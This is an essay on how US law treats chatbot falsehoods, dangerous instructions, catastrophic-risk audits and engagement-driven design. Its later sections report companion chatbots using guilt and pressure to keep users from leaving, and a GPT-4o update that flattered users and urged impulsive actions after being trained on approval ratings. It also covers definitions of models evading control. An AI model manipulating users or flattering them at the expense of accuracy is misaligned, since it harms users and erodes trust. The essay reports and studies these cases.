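
In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about military decorations. The Supreme Court struck down the act, six to three, in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

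The government had argued that false statements of fact deserve no constitutional protection. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, replied that the government's precedents involved defamation, fraud or some other "legally cognizable harm", and that falsity alone had never been enough to remove protection. Two more justices preferred a test closer to intermediate scrutiny, but they too thought the government could protect the honour of its medals by less restrictive means. Kennedy suggested a public database of the real recipients.

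Congress passed a new act in 2013 that applies only to people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. The other falsehoods that American law covers are also linked to harm or gain. Someone who sues for fraud must show that they relied on a lie and lost something as a result. Defamation damages a reputation, and misleading advertising distorts people's decisions about what to buy. California's 2019 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Adam's Law, the state's statute on children and chatbots, separately bars bots from claiming sentience to children.

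The law on harmful advice is hard to apply to chatbots. A doctor who carelessly recommends a dangerous dose can owe the patient damages. But in 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable after two readers of its mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A chatbot that identifies the mushrooms in a user's photo serves strangers, as the book did, but it also answers one person's question about their own situation, as a doctor does.

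*Alvarez* concerned a criminal ban, whereas a reporting duty leaves the false statement legal. The ruling still weakens a state's defence of such a duty. A state can say it needs reports of fraudulent output to enforce its fraud laws, but it has no general law against falsehood to enforce.

### Defamation suits over AI output

A person suing for defamation must generally show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement about them to someone else, and was at fault. A private person usually has to show only carelessness. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was false. Eugene Volokh, a law professor whose posts appear in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, has counted at least nine defamation suits over AI output in American courts.

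Section 230, a federal law, usually shields websites from liability for their users' posts. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion featuring Volokh, argues that this immunity does not extend to text an AI system generates. In 2023, Henderson and his co-authors thought that whether it does depended on a system's design.

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in what was apparently the first of these suits. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled from a gun-rights group. The court relied partly on the warnings ChatGPT had shown the journalist, and partly on the lack of evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this answer would probably be false.

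The activist Robby Starbuck has got further against Google, though his case is still at the first stage. He is suing over 22 statements by its chatbots, including invented accusations of rape and a claim that he had lied about serving in the military. Alvarez had a constitutional right to tell that kind of lie, but someone falsely accused of telling it can sue. In July, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Delaware's rules required only that Starbuck's account be possible, and she applied them generously. She provisionally accepted that a chatbot had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, a figure the chatbot itself had generated. That figure is very poor evidence, and an auditor with access to Google's records could probably replace it with a better one.

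She also gave weight to Starbuck's two complaints to Google's legal department, which he sent before the chatbots produced any of the 22 statements. James Keene makes a similar argument about Google's search summaries, which allegedly described him as serving life for three murders. He says he complained repeatedly from May 2025 and that Google privately apologised, yet false statements continued into September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). A federal judge let part of his case proceed.

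Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, may have the strongest claim. The company says a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after Google's summaries included a false statement that the state's attorney general had sued it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) notes that the company is apparently not a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in January 2026.

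In Germany, two publishers have won an injunction against Google over summaries that linked them to fraud. ASIS International reports that Google left the claims uncorrected after receiving a formal demand. The Munich court can fine Google up to €250,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land.

These cases suggest a modest reporting duty. A developer could report how many complaints it received about false statements concerning named people, how quickly it responded, and whether the statements recurred. It would be reporting only that someone had complained, so it would not have to declare any statement false. However, plaintiffs could use the same records to prove that the developer knew about the statements. Like the doctors who feared that courts would obtain their error reports, developers would have a reason to keep poor records or make complaining difficult.

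### Measuring factual error

An auditor can measure errors that nobody has complained about. The auditor usually starts with a set of questions and an answer key drawn from accepted sources, such as drug labels or court records. The auditor then asks the system each question several times, since its answers vary, and marks each reply as right, wrong or declined. The error rate is the share of all replies that are wrong.

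Auditors should count refusals separately from wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), published by OpenAI, compared two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, and GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly. But o4-mini almost never declined to answer and got 75% wrong, while the newer model declined 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong. If a law had required developers to report only accuracy, o4-mini would have looked slightly better, even though it gave wrong answers nearly three times as often.

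Scores on short questions may not carry over to ordinary use. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists judge about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers and at least one significant problem in 45%. The higher figure includes poor sourcing and missing context, which are partly matters of editorial judgement. Tests that use single questions also can't detect sycophantic errors, which a model makes only when it gives in to a user who pushes back.

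An error rate counts all mistakes equally, so the auditor also needs a severity weight. Suppose a health app makes only two kinds of mistake. It gets pharmacy opening hours wrong fairly often, which sends the user on a wasted trip, and very occasionally it recommends a dangerous dose. The auditor gives the wasted trip a weight of 1 and the dangerous dose a weight of 10,000.

| Mistake | Questions a month | Error rate | Wrong answers | Weight | Weighted total |
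|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy hours | 200,000 | 5% | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous dose | 20,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 |

Mistakes about opening hours are 500 times as common as dosing mistakes, but the dosing mistakes score 20 times as high in total if each one is weighted 10,000 times as heavily. People don't have to agree on the exact weight, because the dosing mistakes score higher at any weight above 500. Without weights, the developer has an incentive to fix the wrong mistakes. Halving its mistakes about opening hours would cut its overall error rate from about 1% to 0.5%, while eliminating every dangerous dose would barely change it.

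The rare mistake is also easy to miss. A random sample of 3,000 of the app's answers would include about 60 on doses, with roughly a 6% chance of catching a dangerous one. If the auditor asked 3,000 dosing questions instead, the chance would be about 95%. A law that requires error rates to be reported therefore needs to specify which subjects auditors must test separately.

Choosing the weights requires a judgement about harm. Doctors made similar judgements for OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) when they wrote criteria for good and bad replies to health questions and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. That works for grading a single conversation, but on a scale that stopped at 10, wrong opening hours would still rank as the bigger problem across the app's traffic.

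### A drug dose and a minimum wage

People with rheumatoid arthritis take the drug methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. If a chatbot tells such a patient to take it daily, an auditor can compare the reply with the drug's official label, and doctors of any political persuasion will agree that the reply is wrong. The auditor has to write the question carefully, because doctors use much higher doses to treat some cancers. A company that reported this error would be stating a fact about its product, so a duty to report it would have a good chance of qualifying for one of the easier constitutional tests.

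A chatbot might write that a $15 federal minimum wage would destroy jobs. In 2021, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that raising the wage to $15 by 2025 would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. An auditor can check whether a chatbot reports those numbers correctly. But economists disagree about whether the jobs would disappear, and whether the reduction in poverty would justify the lost jobs depends on what people value. Many readers would call a reply misleading if it mentioned the lost jobs but left out the poverty figure, even though it contained no false sentence.

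A law that required the developer to report such replies as misinformation would force it to take a side. Misinformation was one of the categories that led to the defeat of California's social media law in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. An official answer key would create the same problem if it included disputed questions, because the developer's published error rate would partly measure its disagreement with the government.

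Claims about a single person can fall on either side of the boundary, so it does not simply separate science from politics. Court records can settle whether Keene is serving a life sentence for murder. But he is also suing over being called a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and there is no exact point at which a dealer becomes big enough to count as a kingpin.

### Reporting the injury instead

A legislature could avoid defining falsehood by requiring reports of injuries and treating a false answer as one possible cause. If a patient went to hospital after taking methotrexate daily, the developer would report the date, the injury and the chatbot's reply, and officials could compare the reply with the drug's label. The OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, similarly describes the Starbuck case as one of reputational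 harm.

This approach fits *Alvarez* well, since harm separates the falsehoods the law can punish from those it can't. It also covers true statements that hurt people, such as accurate instructions a chatbot gives to a suicidal user. A duty to report every injury caused by a chatbot's answers would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, because the developer would have to find out what happened to strangers, much as California wanted companies to estimate their suppliers' emissions. Limiting the duty to injuries the developer has learned about avoids most of that problem.

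But injury reports come late, and sometimes not at all. If a pharmacist catches a wrong dose, there is no injury to report, and the next patient may get the same answer. Wolf River learned of its problem because customers mentioned it, and it would not have known about a customer who chose another installer without saying why. Even a thorough investigator could not list the people who stayed home because of the Biden calls.

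### Election deepfakes

By December 2025, 26 states had addressed deceptive election media directly through laws on political deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in The Federalist (2026). Most of these laws either ban deepfakes or require labels, and courts have been hostile to the broader ones.

California passed two laws on deceptive election content in 2024. AB 2839 restricted such content, and Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged it. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge Mendez (2025) found the whole law unconstitutional, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by Kohls's lawyers. AB 2655 required large platforms to block deceptive material reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Mendez struck that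 law down too, but on the ground that it conflicted with Section 230, as MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports. California has appealed.

Hawaii made it a crime to recklessly distribute "materially deceptive media" that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked the law in January 2026. *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) welcomes the ruling as a victory for satire. Park objected that the law did not require actual harm and relied instead on "a risk assessment based solely on the value judgments and biases" of those enforcing it. Her objection also matters for audits, because a developer required to assess whether its image tool might change votes would have to make the same kind of judgement, although it would have to file paperwork and would not face prison.

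Existing rules can sometimes penalize conduct connected with a lie. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. The Supreme Court has also said, in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A narrow reporting category could build on that. Auditors could test whether chatbots give the right polling dates, registration deadlines and identification rules by checking their answers with each state's election office, and developers could report the errors they confirmed. Such a rule would not cover a convincing fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, which might change far more votes.

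## Dangerous instructions and mass-casualty risk

Accurate answers can also cause harm, such as when a chatbot correctly explains how to make a poison gas. An auditor who measures error rates has to mark that reply as right. A dangerous instruction is guidance that enables someone to cause serious harm they couldn't have caused without it, or could have caused only with much more effort.

This section defines dangerous instructions by their effect, because their subject is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Pharmacology textbooks discuss lethal doses at length, but almost nobody becomes a poisoner because of them. A reply explaining why a mixture keeps going cloudy may look like help with schoolwork, but it could solve the one problem holding an attacker back. The same reply would be useless to someone without equipment.

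### Uplift

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much easier or more likely a harmful act becomes when a person has the model. Someone without the model still has search engines, libraries and acquaintances, so a model that repeats a public web page provides little uplift, however alarming the transcript looks.

Suppose that 1,000 novices and 20 trained specialists each want to carry out some complicated attack.

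| Group | Number who try | Succeed without the model | Succeed with the model | Extra attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 2 (0.2%) | 5 (0.5%) | 3 |
| Specialists | 20 | 8 (40%) | 10 (50%) | 2 |

The model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.2% to 0.5% and a specialist's from 40% to 50%. The specialist gains more in percentage points (10 against 0.3) but less as a ratio (1.25 times against 2.5). A company could publish whichever figure made its product look safer, so a law that requires developers to report uplift should specify the measure and the group. The number of extra attacks also depends on how many people would try, which nobody knows well.

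Small gains can compound when a project has several steps. If an attacker has a 40% chance of completing each of four independent steps, the chance of completing all four is about 2.6%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 56%, which is 1.4 times as high, the overall chance rises to about 9.8%, nearly four times as high. But if the attacker cannot obtain an essential material, the overall chance stays at zero even with better explanations of the other steps.

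### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model can do well on written biology questions and still be of little use to someone doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested how novices performed in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the laboratory work of building a virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

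Only four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the group without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Results on the individual tasks were a little more favourable to AI. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without it. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62, a large improvement.

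The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into competent virologists over a summer, but much weaker evidence against smaller effects. A trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate due to AI, and the four-step project example shows why a gain of 1.4 times per task could still matter.

The trial also cannot show how much help later models provide. By December 2026 the models it tested were more than a year old, and people had gained more practice with chatbots. The results are weak evidence about trained scientists too, because they have different gaps in their knowledge. Repeating the trial with newer models would show whether uplift is growing, but a study that takes a whole summer is too slow to run before every release. Developers will usually have to assess a new model with written tests and expert judgement, and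 use occasional trials to check whether those tests predict what people can do.

### Catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois

The three American states that regulate the most capable models define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. California's definition appears in *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in the online archive AGORA. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes New York's definition as identical. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats it.

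| Part of the definition | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Scale | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property |
| Event | A single incident |
| Weapons | Expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon |
| Autonomous crime | A cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight |
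| Loss of control | A model that evades the control of its developer or user |
| Exclusions | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; harm involving other software to which the model did not materially contribute |

The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work on the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. An earlier version of New York's act set a stricter test. According to Gluck, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and the developer's actions had to be a "substantial factor" in it.

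These thresholds exclude some frightening events. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans and made 17 others ill. A similar attack carried out with a chatbot's help would fall below the casualty threshold, so it would count only if it caused more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A developer might still have to assess the risk beforehand, though, because an anthrax attack could foreseeably injure far more people.

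The list of conduct excludes even more. It doesn't include expert help with an ordinary bomb, though the truck bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 killed 168 people. It apparently doesn't include help for a human hacker either. The clause on cyberattacks covers conduct without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network would seem to fall outside it. The only dangerous chatbot instructions these laws plainly cover are those for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

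The law firm Akerman says that several important terms are undefined, including "single incident", "expert-level assistance" and "meaningful human oversight", and that it is unclear whether the reference to murder covers a model that only assists a human killer. Akerman still expects a vagueness challenge to be difficult, because courts tolerate more uncertainty in civil regulation than in criminal law.

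### The exclusion for public information

All three definitions exclude the risk from information in a model's output if the public can already get it in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model like those behind chatbots). This exclusion is a legal version of uplift, since a developer has to consider only what its model adds to public sources. Without it, a model that could recite an old chemistry textbook might count as a catastrophic risk even though the book was available in university libraries.

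In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

Because the other source cannot be a foundation model, developers can't argue that a dangerous method is already public, and that their own models added nothing, just because a competitor's chatbot gave it out. But if someone copied the chatbot's answer onto a website, the wording would still let a developer argue that the website was a separate source.

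The exclusion also sets a narrower test than uplift because it compares only information. A model can also help by finding the relevant facts among thousands of papers, translating them, and working out why an experiment failed. Each fact might be public even if the combination is not. A regulator would have a decent argument that a model's tutoring is not in a "substantially similar form" to published papers, but a developer could reply that the tutoring conveyed no new information. If legislators meant to adopt uplift as the standard, they could have excluded output that gives no meaningful additional help to a person with ordinary access to public sources. That would have been closer to the trial by Hong and colleagues, which compared people who had AI with people who had the internet.

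### What the Illinois audit checks

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 after it passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5. It is now Public Act 104-0538. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives January 1, 2027 as the law's effective date, and the audit duty begins on January 1, 2028. A company that first crosses the revenue threshold after that date has 90 days before its audit duty starts.

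The auditor has to determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act on safety frameworks. That section requires a developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer sets the thresholds for that decision itself. For example, a developer might promise to have outside biologists test each new model, and to delay release if novices do much better with the model than without it. The auditor can check whether the biologists did the tests, what they found, and whether managers followed the rule, but does not have to decide whether "much better" was a sensible threshold.

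An audit can reach the substance in one way, because the same section forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. If a company told the public that its model gave no help with biological weapons while its own tests showed that it did, an auditor checking compliance with the section would have to report this. The developer must let auditors see unredacted versions of everything the act requires it to publish, but it may make them read the material on its premises and restrict their notes.

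The act also tries to keep auditors independent. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. According to Akerman, a developer that fails to hire an auditor, or breaks its own framework, can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

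New York could have required outside audits before Illinois did. The NYU Stern Center writes that New York's audit clause was "quietly stripped" after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Gluck's comparison of New York's act with California's suggests another reason. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments brought New York's act closer to California's, which had no audit requirement. Both explanations can be true, because companies working in both states had reason to want one set of rules.

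### The audits promised to the White House

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary pledge that includes outside audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended), have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent outsider to assess whether the controls work, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this.

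The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, along with models that hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. It doesn't limit cybersecurity risks to cases where no human is in charge, so it seems to cover a model that helps a human hacker, which the state definitions apparently do not. But the public accounts don't specify a number of casualties, an amount of damage or a baseline for uplift. An auditor could treat any help with a chemical weapon as a failure of the controls, or only help that someone couldn't find in a library.

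The accord also gives auditors a more ambitious task than Illinois does. They are to assess whether a company's controls work, and a company could fail that test even if it had kept every promise in its framework. But Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcing the pledge.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed in December to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors may therefore be in place a month before the standards are. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The published commitments don't require a company to release the findings,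 and under the accord the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

Illinois lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's act, provided the federal rules also require independent audits. A voluntary pledge with no published standard probably wouldn't qualify.

### The dispute over whether AI output is protected speech

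None of these laws forbids a model from producing particular instructions. A stronger law might, and whether courts upheld it would depend partly on whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that it mostly doesn't. He is a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, and he fears that safety laws would fail, or do much less good, if courts applied the strictest tests to them. Volokh, Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson lean toward protection in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). The think tank TechFreedom also considers AI output protected speech.

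Salib starts from the premise that protected speech needs a speaker with First Amendment rights, which an AI system lacks because the Constitution gives those rights to humans. Volokh and his co-authors agree that current AI programs have no rights of their own, so the dispute is about which people, if any, have rights in the output.

Salib argues that the people who made a model don't communicate through it. Nobody at the company writes the replies or can predict them in detail, and the point of the product is that it can write almost anything, including opinions its makers would reject. He compares the makers to parents, who do not speak whenever their child does. Volokh and his co-authors think the makers' free speech rights may protect some output, since companies shape their models' answers.

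Salib's premise is strong for weapons instructions, because a company that trains its model to withhold them can hardly claim that they are its own message. The premise is weak for output that a company deliberately trained its model to give, such as a polite refusal to rank religions.

Salib also argues that a chatbot's answer is not the speech of the user or the company. People question a chatbot to get something they hadn't already thought of, so the answer is no more their speech than another person's answer is. A corporation's speech rights come from the people in it, so it has no speech claim if none of them is speaking. The argument about users is weaker when someone directs a model through ten drafts of a speech and then delivers it. In that case Salib would protect the model as a tool for speech, much as the law protects theatres, but less strictly than the speech itself. A would-be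 attacker who wants instructions for private use is in a different position, because he isn't preparing to say anything to anyone.

Readers' rights are the harder problem for Salib's argument. Volokh and his co-authors think that users' rights to hear and speak probably matter more than companies' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The law violated American readers' First Amendment rights, even though foreign governments had no such rights to assert.

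Salib accepts that people have a protected interest in hearing speakers who lack rights. But he argues that the law protects this interest less strongly, so courts should use intermediate scrutiny or something more lenient. *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) gives his argument some support. American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist in person, and the Supreme Court let the government refuse him a visa for any legitimate, honestly held reason. However, the decision rested heavily on the government's power over immigration, and officials have no comparable power over chatbots.

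The disagreement is therefore about how strong a reader's rights are when the text has no protected speaker. For most chatbot answers, Volokh and his co-authors seem to have the stronger argument. A ban on AI-written criticism of the president would harm readers whether or not the software had rights. Step-by-step help with a nerve agent has far less to do with public debate, and a court that generally protected readers could still uphold a narrow rule against it.

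### Instructions as part of a crime

Even human speech can lose its First Amendment protection when it forms part of a crime. The Supreme Court took this view in *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), which is why a robber's note to a bank clerk isn't protected. A chemist who tells a terrorist how to make a weapon, knowing what it is for, is helping to commit a crime and cannot use free speech as a defense.

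Liability for dangerous instructions depends on knowledge and intent. In 1993 a hired killer murdered three people in Maryland, following advice from a manual called *Hit Man*. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin, and in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment didn't block the suit. But Paladin had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. Similarly, federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the instructions to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that the student intends to use them for one.

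A chatbot has no intent that criminal law recognises, and its developer usually doesn't know what a given user is planning. The developer comes closer to knowing if its monitoring software flags a user who has announced an attack and employees let the conversation continue. Even then, the exception would cover only help for that user, so a state couldn't rely on it to withhold the same explanation from every chemistry student.

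The test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) also fits instructions poorly. It lets the government punish people for advocating crime only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to do so. A recipe contains no advocacy, and an attacker may need months to use it. Salib lists *Brandenburg* among the tests that would endanger safety laws, because a useful law has to apply long before an attack is imminent.

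### Whether a mandatory safety test is content-based

Gluck notes that neither California's law nor New York's requires any specific test. If a legislature made every developer measure, before release, whether its model helps novices with biological weapons, someone would have to read and grade the model's replies. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a rule isn't content-based merely because an official has to read a sign to apply it. But a rule that singles out a subject normally is content-based, so a required test on biological weapons normally would be too.

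The government could argue that it cares only about what the replies enable people to do. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the government said that a federal ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist organisations regulated conduct. The Court answered that, for people who wanted to give advice, the ban regulated speech on the basis of content, because it applied only to advice that drew on specialised knowledge. It still upheld the ban, six to three, because the interest in preventing terrorism was so strong and the ban did not restrict independent advocacy.

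If courts treat AI output as protected speech, a weapons test would probably be content-based, but courts might well uphold it. Preventing mass deaths is about as compelling as a government interest can be. The distinction in *Holder* between specialised and general knowledge also resembles the state definitions, which cover "expert-level assistance" and exclude public information. That exclusion helps a state show that its law is narrowly tailored, because it leaves people free to learn from a chatbot what they could have learned from a book. A duty only to run the test would burden speech less than a ban on releasing models that fail it. If Salib is right, the government would find the test even easier to defend.

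Publishing the results raises a separate problem of compelled speech, because the developer writes the summary. California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Akerman thinks such disclosures look factual and contrasts them with the opinions on hate speech that California demanded from social media companies. Akerman also compares SB 315 favourably with Colorado's AI act, which Colorado repealed after xAI sued and the federal government joined the case.

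Akerman wrote before the Ninth Circuit's November 2026 ruling on climate disclosures, which is a less favourable comparison for the AI laws. The court objected to reports on climate-related financial risk partly because they required predictions, and an estimate of how likely a model is to contribute to a mass killing is a prediction about what strangers will do. The AI laws are easier to defend in some ways, because developers choose their own thresholds and nobody disputes that 51 deaths would be a serious harm. A legislature could still reduce the legal risk by requiring developers to report facts about the product from tests they have run, such as how many novices completed a harmless substitute task with and without the model. California has more reason than Illinois to draft this way, because the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in California but not in Illinois.

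## Engagement-driven design and the evidence of harm

An attacker may need only one answer from a chatbot to cause harm, but other harms could build up over months of conversation in which every reply looks harmless. These harms come from how the company built the product. Engagement-driven design means features or training choices that lead people to use a product for longer or more often, whatever the designer's motive or the effect on the user. It includes both a language tutor that gets someone to practise every day and an app that keeps a teenager awake until three in the morning.

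Heavy use, dependence and injury are different, and evidence of one is often mistaken for evidence of another. Heavy use means spending a lot of time with a chatbot or sending it a lot of messages. Dependence means that a person feels a need for the chatbot, suffers without it or struggles to stop. An injury leaves the person worse off, for example through depression, self-harm or a lost friendship. A programmer who works with a chatbot all day is a heavy user but may feel no distress when it goes offline.

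### The parts of the design

Engagement matters most commercially for companion chatbots, conversational AI systems that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so longer use tends to increase revenue, as De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) point out in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. General assistants such as ChatGPT share many of these features.

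| Part | How it could raise use | How that could injure someone |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | A message brings back a person who had put the phone down | Lost sleep; a relapse for someone trying to quit |
| Persistent memory | The user never has to explain things again, and switching to another product means starting over | A delusion or a grudge carries over from one conversation to the next |
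| Session length | Replies end with a question, and nothing marks a stopping point | Less time for sleep, work and other people |
| Human-like persona | The user comes back for company as well as answers | Misplaced trust; grief if the company changes the character |
| Appeals when the user leaves | Guilt or curiosity delays the exit | Pressure on a lonely person who had decided to stop |
| Training on user approval | The model learns to write what people enjoy reading | Encouragement for a false belief or a reckless plan |

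None of the main chatbot experiments isolated the effect of notifications or time limits, so the case against endless sessions rests largely on experience with phones and social media. California still requires companion apps to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill.

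### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user in 200 conversations per app, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot before saying goodbye. Two people then judged the chatbot's replies to the goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of these replies tried to hold the user with guilt, curiosity, pressure or pretend force. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no such replies, which shows that companion chatbots don't have to behave this way.

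To test whether the appeals work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye, and randomly assigned the bot's reply. After a polite farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. When the bot replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Appeals that used guilt or pretend force had smaller effects. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after an appeal, and in about three-quarters of them the user had repeated that they were leaving.

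The experiment is strong evidence that a few words can delay a user's exit, but a delay of a minute and a half is not an injury. The tactic may not even raise use in the long run, because in another experiment it made people more inclined to stop using the app. The test of the six apps also cannot establish that anyone planned the appeals. Some of these apps host characters that users create, and a model trained on a lot of romantic fiction may produce clingy dialogue even if no one instructs it to.

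### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Unlike with notifications, a company cannot simply switch it off. Sycophancy appears only in words, but much of it comes from training. Developers collect people's ratings of replies and train the model to write replies that score well. If people rate agreement above correction, the model learns to agree without being told to. A company can therefore describe a flattering reply as speech, while a regulator can describe the rating system behind it as product design.

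The best-documented example is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing it on April 28. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though some may not have used the new version.

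The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company explained that its changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's memory made the effect stronger and that OpenAI had run no test for excessive agreeableness. Some testers sensed that the model was slightly off. But good ratings from ordinary users who tried it persuaded the company to go ahead, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Those ratings were a poor check, because people usually rate a model well when it flatters them.

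### Who would have had to report the update

OpenAI probably did not have to report its April 2025 update to anyone. The American laws on AI incidents were not yet in force, and most of them would not cover the same update today. It fell far short of the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. A law that required reports of serious injuries would apply only if someone linked an injury to the few days the update was live and OpenAI learned of it.

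California's existing law on companion chatbots comes a little closer. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee notes. If ChatGPT counted as a companion chatbot, a bad update might increase that number. But officials would see the increase many months later, in an annual total that wouldn't show that a change in training had caused it.

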